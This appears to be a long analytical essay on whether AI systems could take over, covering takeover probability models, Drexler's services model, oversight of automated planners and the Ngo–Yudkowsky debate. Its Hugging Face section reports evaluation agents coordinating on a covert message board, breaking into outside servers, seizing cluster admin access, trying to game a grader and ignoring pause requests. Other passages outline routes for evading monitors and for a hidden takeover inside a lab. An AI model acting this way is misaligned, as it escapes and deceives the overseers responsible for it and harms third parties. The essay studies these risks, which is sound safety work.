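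Grace allows for exceptions, since some problems depend more on the best single mind than on total effort. If no individual can solve mathematics problems above a certain difficulty, humanity as a whole can't either, and a system only slightly better than the best mathematician could outdo everyone. She also guesses that AI systems will be better than humans at absorbing recorded knowledge and at coordinating. Some knowledge isn't on the internet. People pick up habits by living with others, and a factory embodies its builders' ideas even if its owner can't explain them. AI systems could learn from these sources too if people gave them the same opportunities.

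The obvious reply to Grace is that AI systems can form groups too. Developers can run as many copies of a trained system as they have computers for, and the copies may work faster than people. Suppose the Manhattan Project took 100,000 people three years, or 300,000 person-years of work. If 100,000 copies of a system each worked ten times as fast as one of those people, they would do a million person-years of work every year and match the project's total in under four months. This is a poor estimate for the bomb itself, because much of the work was building and running enormous plants, and faster thinking doesn't speed up physical processes such as concrete setting. It is a better estimate for a project that is done entirely on computers and divides easily into parts.

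Grace agrees that quantity matters. If all AI systems together were only slightly more capable than von Neumann, they probably couldn't take over the world, but if they matched a million human civilisations, they probably could. The danger depends on the share of their labour they spend gaining power for themselves. If most systems spend most of their time on the jobs people gave them, that share could stay small for years, and people could get practice at dealing with the exceptions.

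Defenders of the risk argument also reply that what a slightly superhuman system could do hardly matters, because developers will keep building stronger systems until some could take over. This would be right if nothing else changed, but people would also be learning how to control AI systems and might use some systems to monitor others. A soldier with modern weapons could defeat far more swordsmen than a medieval soldier could, but no single soldier can conquer a country today because other soldiers have modern weapons too. This comparison is much less reassuring if the monitoring systems cooperate with the ones they monitor, which might be easy for copies of the same model.

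### Defenders with tools

Grace's point that AI agents compete with people who have the best available tools also applies to takeover. If those tools keep the capability gap between people and agents small, agents would gain power slowly, giving governments time to respond, for example by subsidising human involvement.

The objection is about what people could do with their tools, but people don't always use them. A firm might own excellent software for detecting intruders and leave it switched off on the one machine that matters. Defenders also have to protect many things at once, so an attacker can look for one they forgot. Grace acknowledges that there might be no tool as capable as a given agent, because it may be impossible to train a system to that level without producing an agent.

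The objection gives some reason to expect takeover to require more capability, but how much more depends on how widely people share and use defensive tools. The objection is also weaker for a sudden attack than for a long economic contest. Someone who loses a contract to an AI agent can buy better software and try again, but a hospital that loses its records in an attack can't recover them by installing better software afterward.

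### Room above the best humans

Tic-tac-toe leaves no room for improvement because it is easy, but Grace notes that a task can also leave none because it is too hard. The weather is chaotic, so tiny measurement errors grow until a forecast is useless, and an AI system probably couldn't forecast much further ahead than people can. If politics is like this, even a brilliant plan for controlling a country might fail within weeks because of events nobody could have predicted.

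In competitive tasks, a gain on one side may soon disappear because the other side improves too. Grace imagines much better advertisements that soon meet much more resistant customers, and superb AI prosecutors who face superb AI defence lawyers. But a system that gets better at persuasion before anyone gets better at resisting it could do a lot in the meantime.

Grace also thinks there is probably a lot of room to improve on human performance where human methods are clumsy. People can keep only a few digits in their heads, so it was predictable that calculators would beat them at arithmetic. She says she uses her intuitions about water to think about macroeconomics, which suggests that a mind with better methods could do better. Overall, she guesses that there is a lot of room above human level in the domains that matter, but she doesn't think this is obvious.

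Some people who reject the objection point to ribosomes, the molecular machines that build proteins from genetic instructions, as evidence that physics allows engineering well beyond what humans can design. They are evidence of that, but evolution produced them by an immense amount of trial and error, so they aren't evidence of how far a system could get by thinking, without years of experiments. A more convincing reply is that a takeover wouldn't require room for improvement at everything. A system that forecasts the weather no better than we do might still be far better at breaking into computers. The question is whether the tasks with plenty of room for improvement are enough for some route to power.

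### Money, allies and trust

Grace points out that money, social standing, allies and a reputation for being trustworthy also help people gain power. She says she knows of no reason to think that an advantage in intelligence must eventually beat an advantage in these. Elephants are smarter than gnats but don't rule them. People with an IQ of 130 earn roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, which is far from controlling the economy. Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, isn't a major force in the world, and elected representatives are only slightly more intelligent than average.

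Someone might answer that humans are all so similar in intelligence that these comparisons reveal little. Grace replies with chess, where the best and worst human players are about 2,000 points apart on the Elo rating scale, while amateur play may be only 400 to 2,800 points above random moves. On that scale, a player who is $D$ points ahead of an opponent has an expected score per game of

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

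where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. At $D = 2{,}000$, the weaker player can expect to score about one point in 100,000 games. So humans certainly differ enormously at chess.

But chess players differ in how much they have practiced as well as in intelligence. Politicians may be only a little more intelligent than other people, yet they are probably much better at politics. Carlsmith's condition concerns performance at tasks like politics, and Bales and colleagues likewise say that the argument doesn't need a unified notion of general intelligence. We therefore can't learn much from IQ figures about what would happen if a system were as far ahead of everyone at political strategy as the best chess players are ahead of the worst.

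Grace's point about position is more convincing. An AI system starts without property, a vote, legal rights or friends in government. If it does valuable work, its owners will probably collect the money, so working well need not make it richer. Most of the knowledge it produces will also go to its customers, because selling its work is easier than building a private stock of technology to rival everyone else's.

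These disadvantages would shrink if a system could use its abilities to get what it lacks, such as by hacking well enough to steal money or persuading well enough to win allies. Grace herself imagines very persuasive systems whose claims to be an oppressed minority create a constant risk that people will willingly give them power. People might also do so for more ordinary reasons, such as convenience. The less power people give a system, the more capability it would need to take power, so how much capability is dangerous depends partly on how people choose to use AI.

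### A plan with ten stages

If taking over requires money, allies, secrecy and technical skill, then a system that is excellent at one of these may still fail. A simple model shows how much difference a single weakness can make. Suppose a plan has $n$ stages, each of which must succeed, and stage $i$ succeeds with probability $p_i$ independently of the others. The chance that the whole plan works is

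$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n$$

If a system has a 90% chance of succeeding at each of ten stages, its chance of completing all ten is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. If its chance at one of those stages is only 10%, the overall chance falls to $0.9^9 \times 0.1$, or about 4%.

Improving a stage where the system is already strong barely helps. Raising one of the other stages from 90% to 99% would increase the overall chance of success from about 3.9% to 4.3%, while raising the weak stage from 10% to 90% would multiply it by nine. This is the strongest argument that breadth matters and that developers could make a very capable system much safer by leaving out one ability.

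The model leaves out several things. A system might be able to retry the weak stage. Three independent tries would raise the chance of getting past it from 10% to $1 - 0.9^3$, or about 27%, and the whole plan's chance of success to about 10%. The system might also hire someone, or use a tool, to do what it does badly. For example, a system that can't handle laboratory equipment might pay a laboratory. If a contractor who doesn't know the purpose of the job would succeed at the weak stage 60% of the time, the plan would work about 23% of the time.

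The tries may not be independent, though. If the system fails because it misunderstands how a bank checks identities, it will probably fail the same way next time, and so will a thousand copies with the same misunderstanding. In the extreme case, three tries are no more likely to succeed than one. Correlation between stages, however, raises the chance of success. If ten stages that each succeed 90% of the time all depend on the same thing, such as whether a certain security team is awake, they may succeed or fail together, and then the plan works 90% of the time rather than 35%.

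Failures can also alert defenders. Suppose each failed try at the weak stage has a 50% chance of exposing the plan and ending it. Three tries would then give the whole plan about a 6% chance of success instead of 10%. Even unlimited tries would give only about 7%, because the system would probably be caught before it succeeded.

| Plan | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Ten stages at 90% | 35% |
| Nine stages at 90%, one at 10% | 4% |
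| The same, with three independent tries at the weak stage | 10% |
| Three tries, where each failure has a 50% chance of ending the plan | 6% |
| Unlimited tries, with the same risk of exposure | 7% |
| One try, with a contractor who succeeds 60% of the time at the weak stage | 23% |

All of these numbers are invented, and nobody knows how many stages a real takeover would have. A system that understood its own weaknesses would also choose a plan that avoided them if one existed. So a missing ability provides good protection only if every workable plan needs it and the system can't easily buy or borrow it. The protection is stronger if failed attempts are easy to detect and somebody is watching for them.

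### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated at OpenAI's offices for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found in about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. They relied heavily on AI agents to read this material, and those agents were often unreliable, so some of the report's percentages are rough.

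OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The agents ran with reduced safeguards and were supposed to be isolated from one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some tasks may have been impossible. Agents that got stuck found a way to leave messages for each other. About 1,200 used the same message board, and about 700 took part in the attack.

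The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers to their tasks without solving them, but their recorded reasoning shows that they expected an automated grader to check how they got the answers. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face were looking for clues about the grader. The agents weren't after money or control. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how they got the answers, so their efforts didn't improve their scores.

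The attack relied mainly on skill with software, including the ability to find previously unknown flaws and combine several of them. It also took persistence and some ability to manage others. OpenAI reports that the agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. By 19 July, agents had also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

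Wijk and colleagues conclude that the group of agents reached milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. Some experiments were likely to ruin the task of whichever agent ran them, so a lone agent would have had little reason to run them. On the message board, some agents recruited others that were nearly out of budget and pressed them to take the risk. One coordinator sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. These results fit Grace's view that cooperation is a large source of power, but they also suggest that AI agents can gain that power without anyone granting it.

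The agents cooperated imperfectly, duplicating work, getting in each other's way and ignoring requests to pause. Some looked at the message board, judged the activity unethical and declined to join. When the period under investigation ended on 13 July, the group still hadn't found a general method of fooling the grader, despite working on it for days.

The incident also complicates the idea that failures alert defenders. A team at OpenAI noticed an agent using a message board in late May. In early July, heavy activity by agents caused an outage, and the security team happened to erase the board when it repaired and rebuilt the affected service. But the people in charge of the response didn't know how significant the messages were, testing resumed, and the agents had a new board by 8 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed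 or failed to act on several such warning signs. OpenAI says its system for monitoring the models' reasoning, which is the tool Grace's objection requires, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but the company wasn't running it on these tests.

These events were a long way from large-scale harm. Neither investigation describes deaths or anything close to a trillion dollars of damage, and OpenAI says the events didn't affect its customers' data or the availability of its products. The agents depended on OpenAI's computers. Activity on the board dropped as many of their runs ended on 12 July, and Hugging Face cut off their access the next day. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. The attack also didn't test most of the abilities a takeover might need. The agents didn't have to raise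 money, win over officials or operate anything in the physical world, and when one suggested emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, another refused.

This restraint doesn't show that the agents were incapable of worse. Wijk and colleagues didn't investigate whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances. OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and surrounding software it uses in ChatGPT. That is encouraging about what the models tend to do in normal use, but it doesn't show that they are less able to break into things.

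Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, is much more alarmed than the modest damage would suggest. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), which gives her personal view, she writes that compared with the cheating researchers had seen six months earlier, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She expected that within another six months, frontier agents would be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. These agents could recruit newer models and weaken the systems meant to detect them. If the company kept delegating work to AI, they might come to control how it developed its future systems, and might then be able to seize power from governments and militaries that had come to depend on those systems.

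Readers of Cotra's post questioned how a takeover would happen, and several of the routes they listed, such as a sudden coup by robots, seemed unlikely within six months. Her figure is also hard to interpret, because the distance to a takeover has no obvious unit. In the ten-stage model, a plan that has completed five stages has only about a 7% chance of success if the weak stage is among the five that remain. But her route wouldn't require many of the abilities that the agents haven't yet shown. The agents wouldn't need robots or a pathogen if people gave them the company's work, its computers and eventually its customers' trust. A test of hacking skill, one of the abilities developers use to set safety thresholds, would measure what the agents need early in that route but little of what they need later.

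## Why success at narrow tasks need not add up to a dangerous system

If a route to control needs hacking early on and other abilities later, developers might avoid the danger by never putting all those abilities into one system. Evolution had to fit running, lifting and fighting into one human body, but people build cars, cranes and guns as separate machines. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, a 2019 essay on Eric Drexler's work, uses this comparison to explain how AI might develop. A future AI service might run presidential campaigns better than any human and still be unable to design a rocket.

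The argument has three premises:

1. Systems that do bounded tasks can do much of the work people value.
2. A system of this kind lacks other abilities that large-scale harm requires.
3. A collection of such systems need not behave like a single agent with aims of its own.

If all of these are true, people could get most of the benefits of advanced AI without building anything that could take control of their future. Losing that control is the main large-scale harm at issue here, but mass casualties also matter when the narrow systems are tools for chemistry and biology.

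### General ability without a general system

Drexler developed the argument most fully in a 2019 report, where he calls his model Comprehensive AI Services. A service is a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. It delivers a limited result with limited resources in a limited time. Complicated services use simpler ones. For example, a self-driving car that talks to its passengers would have separate components for vision, planning and speech.

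Suppose a client wants something that no existing service can do. On the usual picture of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a single system would learn the new task. In Drexler's "Comprehensive AI Services" model, one service collects the requirements from the client, another proposes a design, others criticise the design, and further services train and test the product. The client gets a system that does only that job. The services can therefore collectively come to do almost anything, although no single service can, and Drexler said in his 2018 talk that this comprehensiveness takes the place of the generality in AGI.

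Some of these products would be agents. Drexler calls a self-driving car an agent because it plans and acts in pursuit of a goal. But he rejects the idea that people need an agent that has open-ended goals and keeps modifying itself. No single service requires every ability, and an agent that could acquire every ability would have to contain the whole process of AI development, which would make that process harder for people to inspect. He thinks even very fast progress in AI wouldn't require such an agent, since separate services could automate the different tasks of AI research.

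Separating development from use also has ordinary engineering advantages. A thousand cars can send their experience to one development centre, which trains an improved version and tests it before release. A car that learned only from its own driving couldn't compete with these cars, because if the centre promptly fixes each new error, only one car in the thousand has to encounter it.

### Bounded work and broad knowledge

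Drexler's favourite example of a bounded service is translation. A translator gets better by knowing more about history, psychology and chemistry, so the best possible translator might know more about the world than any human. Yet it would only turn text in one language into text in another. Each job ends when the translation is finished, and the job doesn't reward the system for gaining influence over what happens next.

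Success at narrow tasks is good evidence that bounded systems can do valuable work, but much weaker evidence that they lack dangerous abilities. Even a system used only for translation might have an expert's understanding of chemistry and politics. Someone who found the right prompt, or trained the system a little further, might put that knowledge to another use.

Drexler has a reply, which is that optimising a system for one task tends to remove its other abilities. A race car can't carry a busload of passengers, and a bus will never set a speed record. Abilities that don't help with the task still use up computation, so a developer who cares about cost has a reason to eliminate them. As a simple model, suppose the developer maximises

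$$J = Q - \lambda C$$

where $Q$ is the quality of the work, $C$ is the amount of computation and $\lambda$ is how heavily the developer weighs computation against quality. An ability that adds $q$ to quality and $c$ to computation is worth keeping only if $q > \lambda c$. Planning a route for a vehicle adds nothing to the quality of a translation, so a well-optimised translator won't be able to do it. Drexler points out that developers can set $\lambda$ higher than the real price of computation in order to get a more limited system.

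Some dangerous abilities also help with the task. Suppose that understanding how governments lose power adds 0.2 to the quality of translations and 1 to computation. A developer with $\lambda = 0.1$ will keep this ability, while one with $\lambda = 0.3$ will remove it and have a slightly worse translator. That may matter little for translation, but a service that runs election campaigns would need dangerous abilities such as persuasion and strategy, and removing them would ruin the product. So optimisation gives the most protection where the useful and dangerous abilities hardly overlap.

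Medical research may be a favourable case. Carlsmith imagines a system skilled at one kind of science but not at hacking, persuasion, investing or military strategy. It seems much less dangerous than a system with all of those skills, and about as useful for curing cancer. Its weakness might also affect how it behaves, since a system that would probably fail to gain or keep power has more reason to cooperate with people and make do with what they give it.

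Planning a defence against nuclear attack is much less favourable. Slate Star Codex points out that there are few past examples to learn from, so a system would need something like common sense, which people seem to get from knowing about thousands of different things. Drexler agrees that some services will need a broad model of the world, reasoning across many domains and the ability to learn as they go. He maintains that they would still be services and needn't be agents. That may be right, but a service with all those abilities has a bounded task without having a narrow capability profile. (Whether hard objectives really require such breadth is a separate question.)

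### When services combine

Drexler thinks it is a mistake to treat a group of advanced AI systems as one agent, as people who write about AI risk sometimes do. One reason is that there is no standard way to combine several agents' preferences into one set. Suppose three services rank plans A, B and C. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. If they vote on each pair, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, so the group's votes don't follow any ranking even though each service's preferences are consistent.

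A client can also use the services to check one another, for example by asking one for a design and another to find faults in it. If the answers look suspicious, the client can take the job to a competitor. Drexler argues that such services would struggle to collude if developers kept them fixed, since a fixed program can't adjust its behaviour to suit another program's purpose.

These points show that a collection needn't have a common aim, but it could still acquire one. In the voting example, anyone could give the group a consistent aim by adding a coordinator that always picks the most profitable plan. Drexler sees no sharp line between safe services and unsafe agents. He accepts that services could be combined into a dangerous agent, and he worries that they might start to behave like one without anybody intending it.

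The Hugging Face incident shows that separation can fail because the systems themselves find a way to communicate, even though OpenAI had meant to keep its agents separate. Developers therefore have to keep checking for this. The incident doesn't refute Drexler's claim that well-designed services can stay separate, because OpenAI's agents were general models rather than the kind of services he has in mind, and nobody had given any of them the job of criticising the others.

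### Many services from one model

Drexler's report came out before large language models became the usual starting point for AI products. He expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but developers now often adapt one foundation model to many jobs, and a simple comparison of costs suggests why.

Suppose that $n$ jobs need automating. Training a separate system for each costs $S$, so the total is $nS$. Training one broad model costs $F$, and adapting it to each job costs $A$, so that total is $F + nA$. The broad model is cheaper when

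$$n > \frac{F}{S - A}$$

Suppose the broad model costs $1 billion, adapting it to each job costs $1 million, and building a separate system for each job costs $50 million. The broad model is then cheaper if there are at least 21 jobs. For a thousand jobs, the separate systems would cost $50 billion, while the broad model and its adaptations would cost $2 billion. These prices are invented, but the result doesn't depend much on them as long as adaptation is cheap and there are many jobs.

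This weakens the argument from narrow systems more than any abstract objection does. Developers can have a reason to build very general models even if no customer asks for one, as in Carlsmith's example of flammable tables.

Drexler has since reconsidered his model and accepts part of this. Before language models, he argued that building one agent with every ability would be harder than building separate services. He now thinks language models weaken this argument considerably, though not decisively, and that general agents may be easier to build than he had supposed. A model that can imitate many kinds of people can also imitate a dangerous agent. But he still thinks services are a good description of how people use AI. The same model can work as a translator, a programmer or a tutor, depending on its instructions and extra training, so general ability makes specialised products easier to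 create. He also still knows of no persuasive reason to prefer one powerful agent to an organisation of systems with particular jobs.

This supports the idea of bounded jobs more than the idea of bounded abilities, because a general model with a narrow job may keep its other abilities.

A further reply is that large models are expensive to run, so once a developer has adapted one to a job, it may save money to train a smaller model to imitate it on that job alone. If making the smaller model costs $2 million and saves a tenth of a cent per request, it pays for itself after two billion requests. A popular translation service might reach that number easily, while one company's refund assistant might never come close. On this reasoning, narrow models will be common for simple jobs repeated an enormous number of times, and general models will do the many rarer jobs, probably including strategic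 advice to chief executives.

Building critics from the same foundation model also weakens Drexler's system of checks. Suppose that three critics each miss a tenth of dangerous designs. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss only one dangerous design in a thousand. If a developer adapted them from the same foundation model and they all miss exactly the same designs, they will miss one in ten, and the second and third critics add nothing. Real critics would fall somewhere in between. On the other hand, few companies can afford to train the best foundation models, so a government that wanted to regulate these models would have only a few companies to deal with.

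### The automated chief executive

Even if every system really were narrow, people could connect several of them to make something that plans. Carlsmith's automated chief executive has four modules:

- one generates plans for the company;
- one predicts how each plan would affect long-term earnings;
- one predicts whether a panel of human judges would call the plan legal and ethical;
- one divides the chosen plan into jobs for other systems.

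The second module only forecasts earnings and doesn't try to raise them. The third only predicts what the judges would say. But when someone connects the modules so that the plan with the highest predicted earnings goes forward, the whole system chooses its actions for their effect on earnings. Carlsmith stresses that the company deliberately built a system that plans, using modules that don't plan on their own.

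The connected system can also do harm that nobody put into any of the parts. Suppose that one plan in a thousand is seriously harmful but gets past the third module, perhaps because the judges would have misunderstood it too. If the first module generates $n$ plans independently, the chance that at least one of them is of this kind is

$$1 - 0.999^n$$

| Plans generated | Chance that at least one is harmful and gets through |
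|---|---|
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | more than 99.99% |

This matters most if harmful plans tend to have higher expected earnings, as a plan to deceive a regulator might, because the second module will then rank them near the top. Making the third module ten times as reliable would help, but with 10,000 plans the chance would still be 63%. A more thorough search finds more good ideas but also exposes more mistakes in the check meant to rule out bad ones.

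The company could put people between the modules. A director might read the winning plan before the allocator divides it up, and a manager might approve each job before another system carries it out. Carlsmith thinks such checks could be useful, but he expects pressure to remove the checks as the systems get faster and waiting for people slows them down more.

Drexler is more optimistic, because he thinks speed matters less for strategy than for tactics. Missiles have to be intercepted too quickly for people to deliberate, but leaders usually have time to evaluate advice about whether to go to war. They also have more reason to make that decision themselves, because the stakes are higher and they don't want to give up their power. In his talk, Drexler imagined a military system that offers commanders several plans with different effects on enemy forces, civilians and international opinion.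 The commanders decide which trade-off to accept, so the system doesn't have to infer their preferences.

Drexler is probably right about the director. A company that adopts a new strategy every few months loses little by having someone read it first. The manager's role is harder to defend. If the allocator issues 10,000 jobs a day and each takes five minutes to check, the company needs 833 hours of checking daily, or more than a hundred people working full time. It will be tempted to check just a sample, but the harm may be visible only in the individual jobs. "Improve our relationship with the regulator" sounds fine as a strategy, but the director may never see the job that involves reading the regulator's private email.

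A human check can also become a formality. Carlsmith remarks that if a person's part in the process doesn't meaningfully constrain what the system does, it may not matter whether a person or a machine does it. A director who has approved two hundred plans in a row, without the time or knowledge to question any of them, isn't much of a safeguard. How often people reject a plan, and what happens to the company's results when they do, would be more informative than whether a person signs off.

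### Narrow tools in human hands

A system that can't make plans can still be dangerous if a person makes the plans. A well-known example comes from drug discovery, where software can propose new molecules and reject those likely to be poisonous. In *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (2022), Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues made such a system favour toxicity, and in under six hours it proposed tens of thousands of molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic. Some were known chemical weapons. The system didn't need to understand people or power to produce this list. Urbina and colleagues didn't make any of the molecules, though, and turning a prediction into a weapon would take much more work.

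Tools that design proteins raise a similar problem. Companies that sell made-to-order DNA use software to screen for dangerous orders. Wittmann and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Nucleic Acid Biosecurity Screening Against Generative Protein Design Tools*, found that some of this software missed many AI-redesigned versions of harmful proteins. Updates let it catch most of them. The tests were done entirely on computers, so they don't show how many of the redesigned proteins would have worked. The results are evidence that a narrow tool can weaken a safeguard, and that defenders can repair it if they find the weakness first.

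These cases show why a system that lacks some abilities may still be dangerous. A system that designs molecules can't raise money, run a laboratory or keep a secret, and it would be harmless if it had to do those things itself. But a person or a government might already be able to do them and lack only the designs. The capabilities that matter are therefore those of the user and the tool together. The tool may add very little for someone with no laboratory skills, so the danger depends a great deal on who can use it.

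Drexler lists criminal use among the main risks of AI services, along with products that harm the people who welcome them. One of his examples is XiaoIce, a chatbot trained to provide emotional support and to make conversations last as long as possible. He thinks the problem of what AI systems might choose to do is relatively tractable, and that people should worry more about what humans will choose to do with them.

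### Which dangers narrowness reduces

Limiting a system to narrow tasks protects best against the system seeking power on its own. To seek power, a system needs some way of representing what it could gain from power, and enough ability to have a chance of success. AlphaZero and a system that designs molecules both lack these, but the molecule designer might still help someone kill a great many people. Making it less capable in other areas, such as politics, would not reduce that risk, so its developers would have to limit who can use it or what it will produce.

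The protection is weaker for a specialised system that already plans and understands its situation. Carlsmith gives the example of a system that is highly skilled at breaking into computers and copying itself. It could spread widely without being any good at science or persuasion. The system is narrow in that it has one outstanding skill, but that skill would help it escape control and get more computers to run on.

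A company could test each of the chief executive's four modules separately, find that none of them pursues an objective, and still learn almost nothing about what they will do together. The company would instead have to test the connected system, with the same number of candidate plans and the same human checks that it will have in use, and test it again whenever someone adds a module or removes a reviewer.

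## Whether hard objectives need general capability

Nobody disputes that a limited system can win at Go. The disagreement is about whether a system could cure a disease or beat every competitor in a market and still be limited. Even an automated chief executive built from four modules needs an understanding of customers, rivals and regulators somewhere inside it.

In a series of online chats in September 2021, Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued about whether hard objectives need general capability. Ngo thought AI systems could become much better than humans at understanding the world while remaining much worse at pursuing goals in it. Yudkowsky thought people underestimate how much these abilities have in common.

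### Red cars and blue cars

Yudkowsky compared the problem to training a system to drive red cars. What the system learns about steering and braking will work just as well in a blue car, so a developer who wants an excellent driver of red cars will also get a driver of blue ones. The developer might get the system to refuse to drive blue cars, but it would still be able to drive them.

His remarks in the chats amount to three inferences:

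1. A system that solves a hard problem has to search through possible actions for ones that lead to good results.
2. A hard problem contains many smaller problems, and training will probably find patterns that help with all of them before it finds a separate solution to each.
3. Those patterns will also help with problems outside the training, such as how to gain power.

Yudkowsky expected that the first good driver to come out of anything like today's training methods would be able to drive both red and blue cars. He agreed that someone could in principle build a red-car driver that was useless in a blue car.

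Search alone doesn't get us from a hard problem to a dangerous system, since AlphaZero searches extremely well but only through positions on a board. The third inference therefore needs a system whose search covers a fairly broad model of the world. Yudkowsky accepted something like this for mathematics. He thought that a system with an enormous memory for shallow patterns in proofs, plus a very deep search, might prove a theorem somewhat beyond human reach without understanding mathematics as deeply as people do. (Ngo had something more impressive in mind, a system that understood mathematics more deeply than humans and perhaps understood nothing else.)

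The inference about shared patterns could fail if there are plenty of examples of every smaller problem, because training might then find a separate solution to each. Ngo also suggested looking at what the training rewards. If a system that designs microscopic machines would get very little extra reward from learning to model people, compared with getting better at engineering, it's hard to see why training would produce a skilled manipulator.

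Yudkowsky replied that evolution rewarded our ancestors for things like chipping hand axes and outwitting each other, and that the resulting brains could also build nuclear reactors, even though evolution hadn't rewarded anyone for building them.

Human evolution is a good example of a narrow pressure producing a very general ability, but Ngo gave reasons to think that AI training differs from evolution. Genes can't carry most of what a parent has learned, so every human has to learn it again, which favours brains that are good at learning new things. A neural network, by contrast, keeps what it learned in training. *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* adds that human brains are very similar to chimpanzee brains, and that the species separated too recently for a major change in the underlying algorithm to seem likely. Ngo credits much of the difference in achievement to accumulated culture.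 AI systems learn from human culture from the start, so he doesn't expect them to make a similar leap later.

Yudkowsky agreed about the effect of genes but not the conclusion. He thought someone who doesn't know what two abilities have in common will imagine them as more separate than they are. Ngo pointed out that ignorance can also have the opposite effect, because we tend to lump abilities together when we don't know how they work. Yudkowsky accepted this. If you had never heard of eyes and ears, you might assume that anything able to see could also hear. So our ignorance is a reason to be less confident, but it doesn't favour either side.

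In their next conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about how much evidence there was for the theory behind the red-car argument. Ngo wanted successful predictions made in advance, because people often overestimate how well an elegant theory fits what they already know. Yudkowsky thought that known facts could still be strong evidence. He concluded that simple patterns in how minds work can apply very widely from the fact that creatures that evolved to run around the savannah went to the moon. He also said that natural selection and humans were the only two major examples of general optimisation to learn from.

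The record of earlier predictions doesn't settle the matter. In a 2008 debate, the economist Robin Hanson expected that developers would have to train AI systems on many specific domains, with little carrying over between them. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, was much more general than Hanson had expected, and more general than Yudkowsky had argued such a simple design would be. But Yudkowsky had also focused on AI systems advancing by improving themselves, and developers then made large gains just by using much more computing power. His argument about self-improvement could still be correct, and Ngo's point was that computing power had turned out to matter first. The argument about search could also be correct and still have something else matter before it.

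### From theorems to experiments

Both men thought theorem-proving was relatively easy to separate from other abilities. Yudkowsky gave several reasons why science would be harder to separate. A computer can check a formal proof, but people have to understand and judge a scientific result. A system that does science also has to model the real world, because it needs hypotheses about it. Science also requires designing experiments, which is a kind of planning because it means searching for a set-up whose results would tell competing hypotheses apart. He put the analysis of data that a system had no part in collecting somewhere between mathematics and active science.

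Ngo thought these requirements came in degrees, since a physicist who analyses particle collider results needs to influence the world much less than a chief executive does. Yudkowsky replied that the amount of influence matters less than the abilities required to have any. If you asked people in the sixteenth century for an mRNA vaccine, the number of doses would hardly matter, because they would lack everything needed to make even one.

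Yudkowsky's example works for abilities that someone either has or lacks, but persistence seems to be a matter of degree. Ngo imagined a system that was excellent at running experiments for a few hours or days but lost track of what it was doing after a week, because its training never rewarded a longer memory. Such a system could do useful science but would be bad at conspiring. Yudkowsky considered memory limits a sensible precaution, but warned that they can fail if a system's inputs contain traces of its own past. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used a message board in roughly this way, so the group could retain information and carry on after individual runs had ended.

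Narrow systems had mastered chess, Go and protein folding, and Ngo predicted that this trend would continue until after AI systems were superhuman at proving theorems, programming, many other office jobs and many kinds of research. We can partly check this prediction. Yudkowsky commented that he could accept an AI system proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem about prime numbers, before anything catastrophic happened. He didn't think the same about an AI system designing microscopic machines that factories made of protein could build. If such machines posed no new kind of difficulty, he said, a successor to AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, could design them just as safely.

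So the two disagreed less about mathematics than about ambitious work in the physical world.

### Long tasks and "wanting"

Nate Soares, who moderated the chats, later argued in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (So8res, 2023) that the ability to finish long tasks, such as a large and novel engineering project, correlates with "wanting" in a behavioural sense. A system wants something in this sense if it keeps turning back towards the same target whatever obstacles it meets. He calls the claim vague and also thinks it's almost true by definition.

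The inference goes from length to surprise, and from surprise to steady pursuit. Nobody can write out a complete plan for a long project, because each step depends on how the previous ones turned out. Suppose a research programme has twenty experiments and each has three possible results. A full plan would have to cover

$$3^{20} \approx 3.5 \text{ billion}$$

different sequences of results. It's much easier to have something that looks at each actual result and works out what to do next. Soares thinks that whatever does this well will act as though it wants the project to succeed.

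Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, objected in the discussion under *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks*. He saw no reason people couldn't ask the system for the best next action after each result. This would take twenty questions, and the system wouldn't need to want anything. If it can work out which action would produce the most of one thing, it can probably do the same for another, so the user's instructions would determine what it pursues.

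Christiano's complaint was that the usual argument for AI risk depends on AI systems having wants that people can't control or test for. Finishing long tasks doesn't show that a system has such wants. Another commenter replied that a system pursuing whatever its instructions specify still wants something in Soares's sense, and that whether people can see and control what it wants is a separate question. That is a fair point about definitions, but it doesn't answer Christiano's complaint.

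Training methods could also break the link. Another commenter imagined a six-month project in which a person rates each hour of the system's work by how helpful it looks. The system might learn to produce an hour's work that the person approves of without developing goals about what happens six months later. It might also do the job worse than a system trained on final results, though how much worse is unknown.

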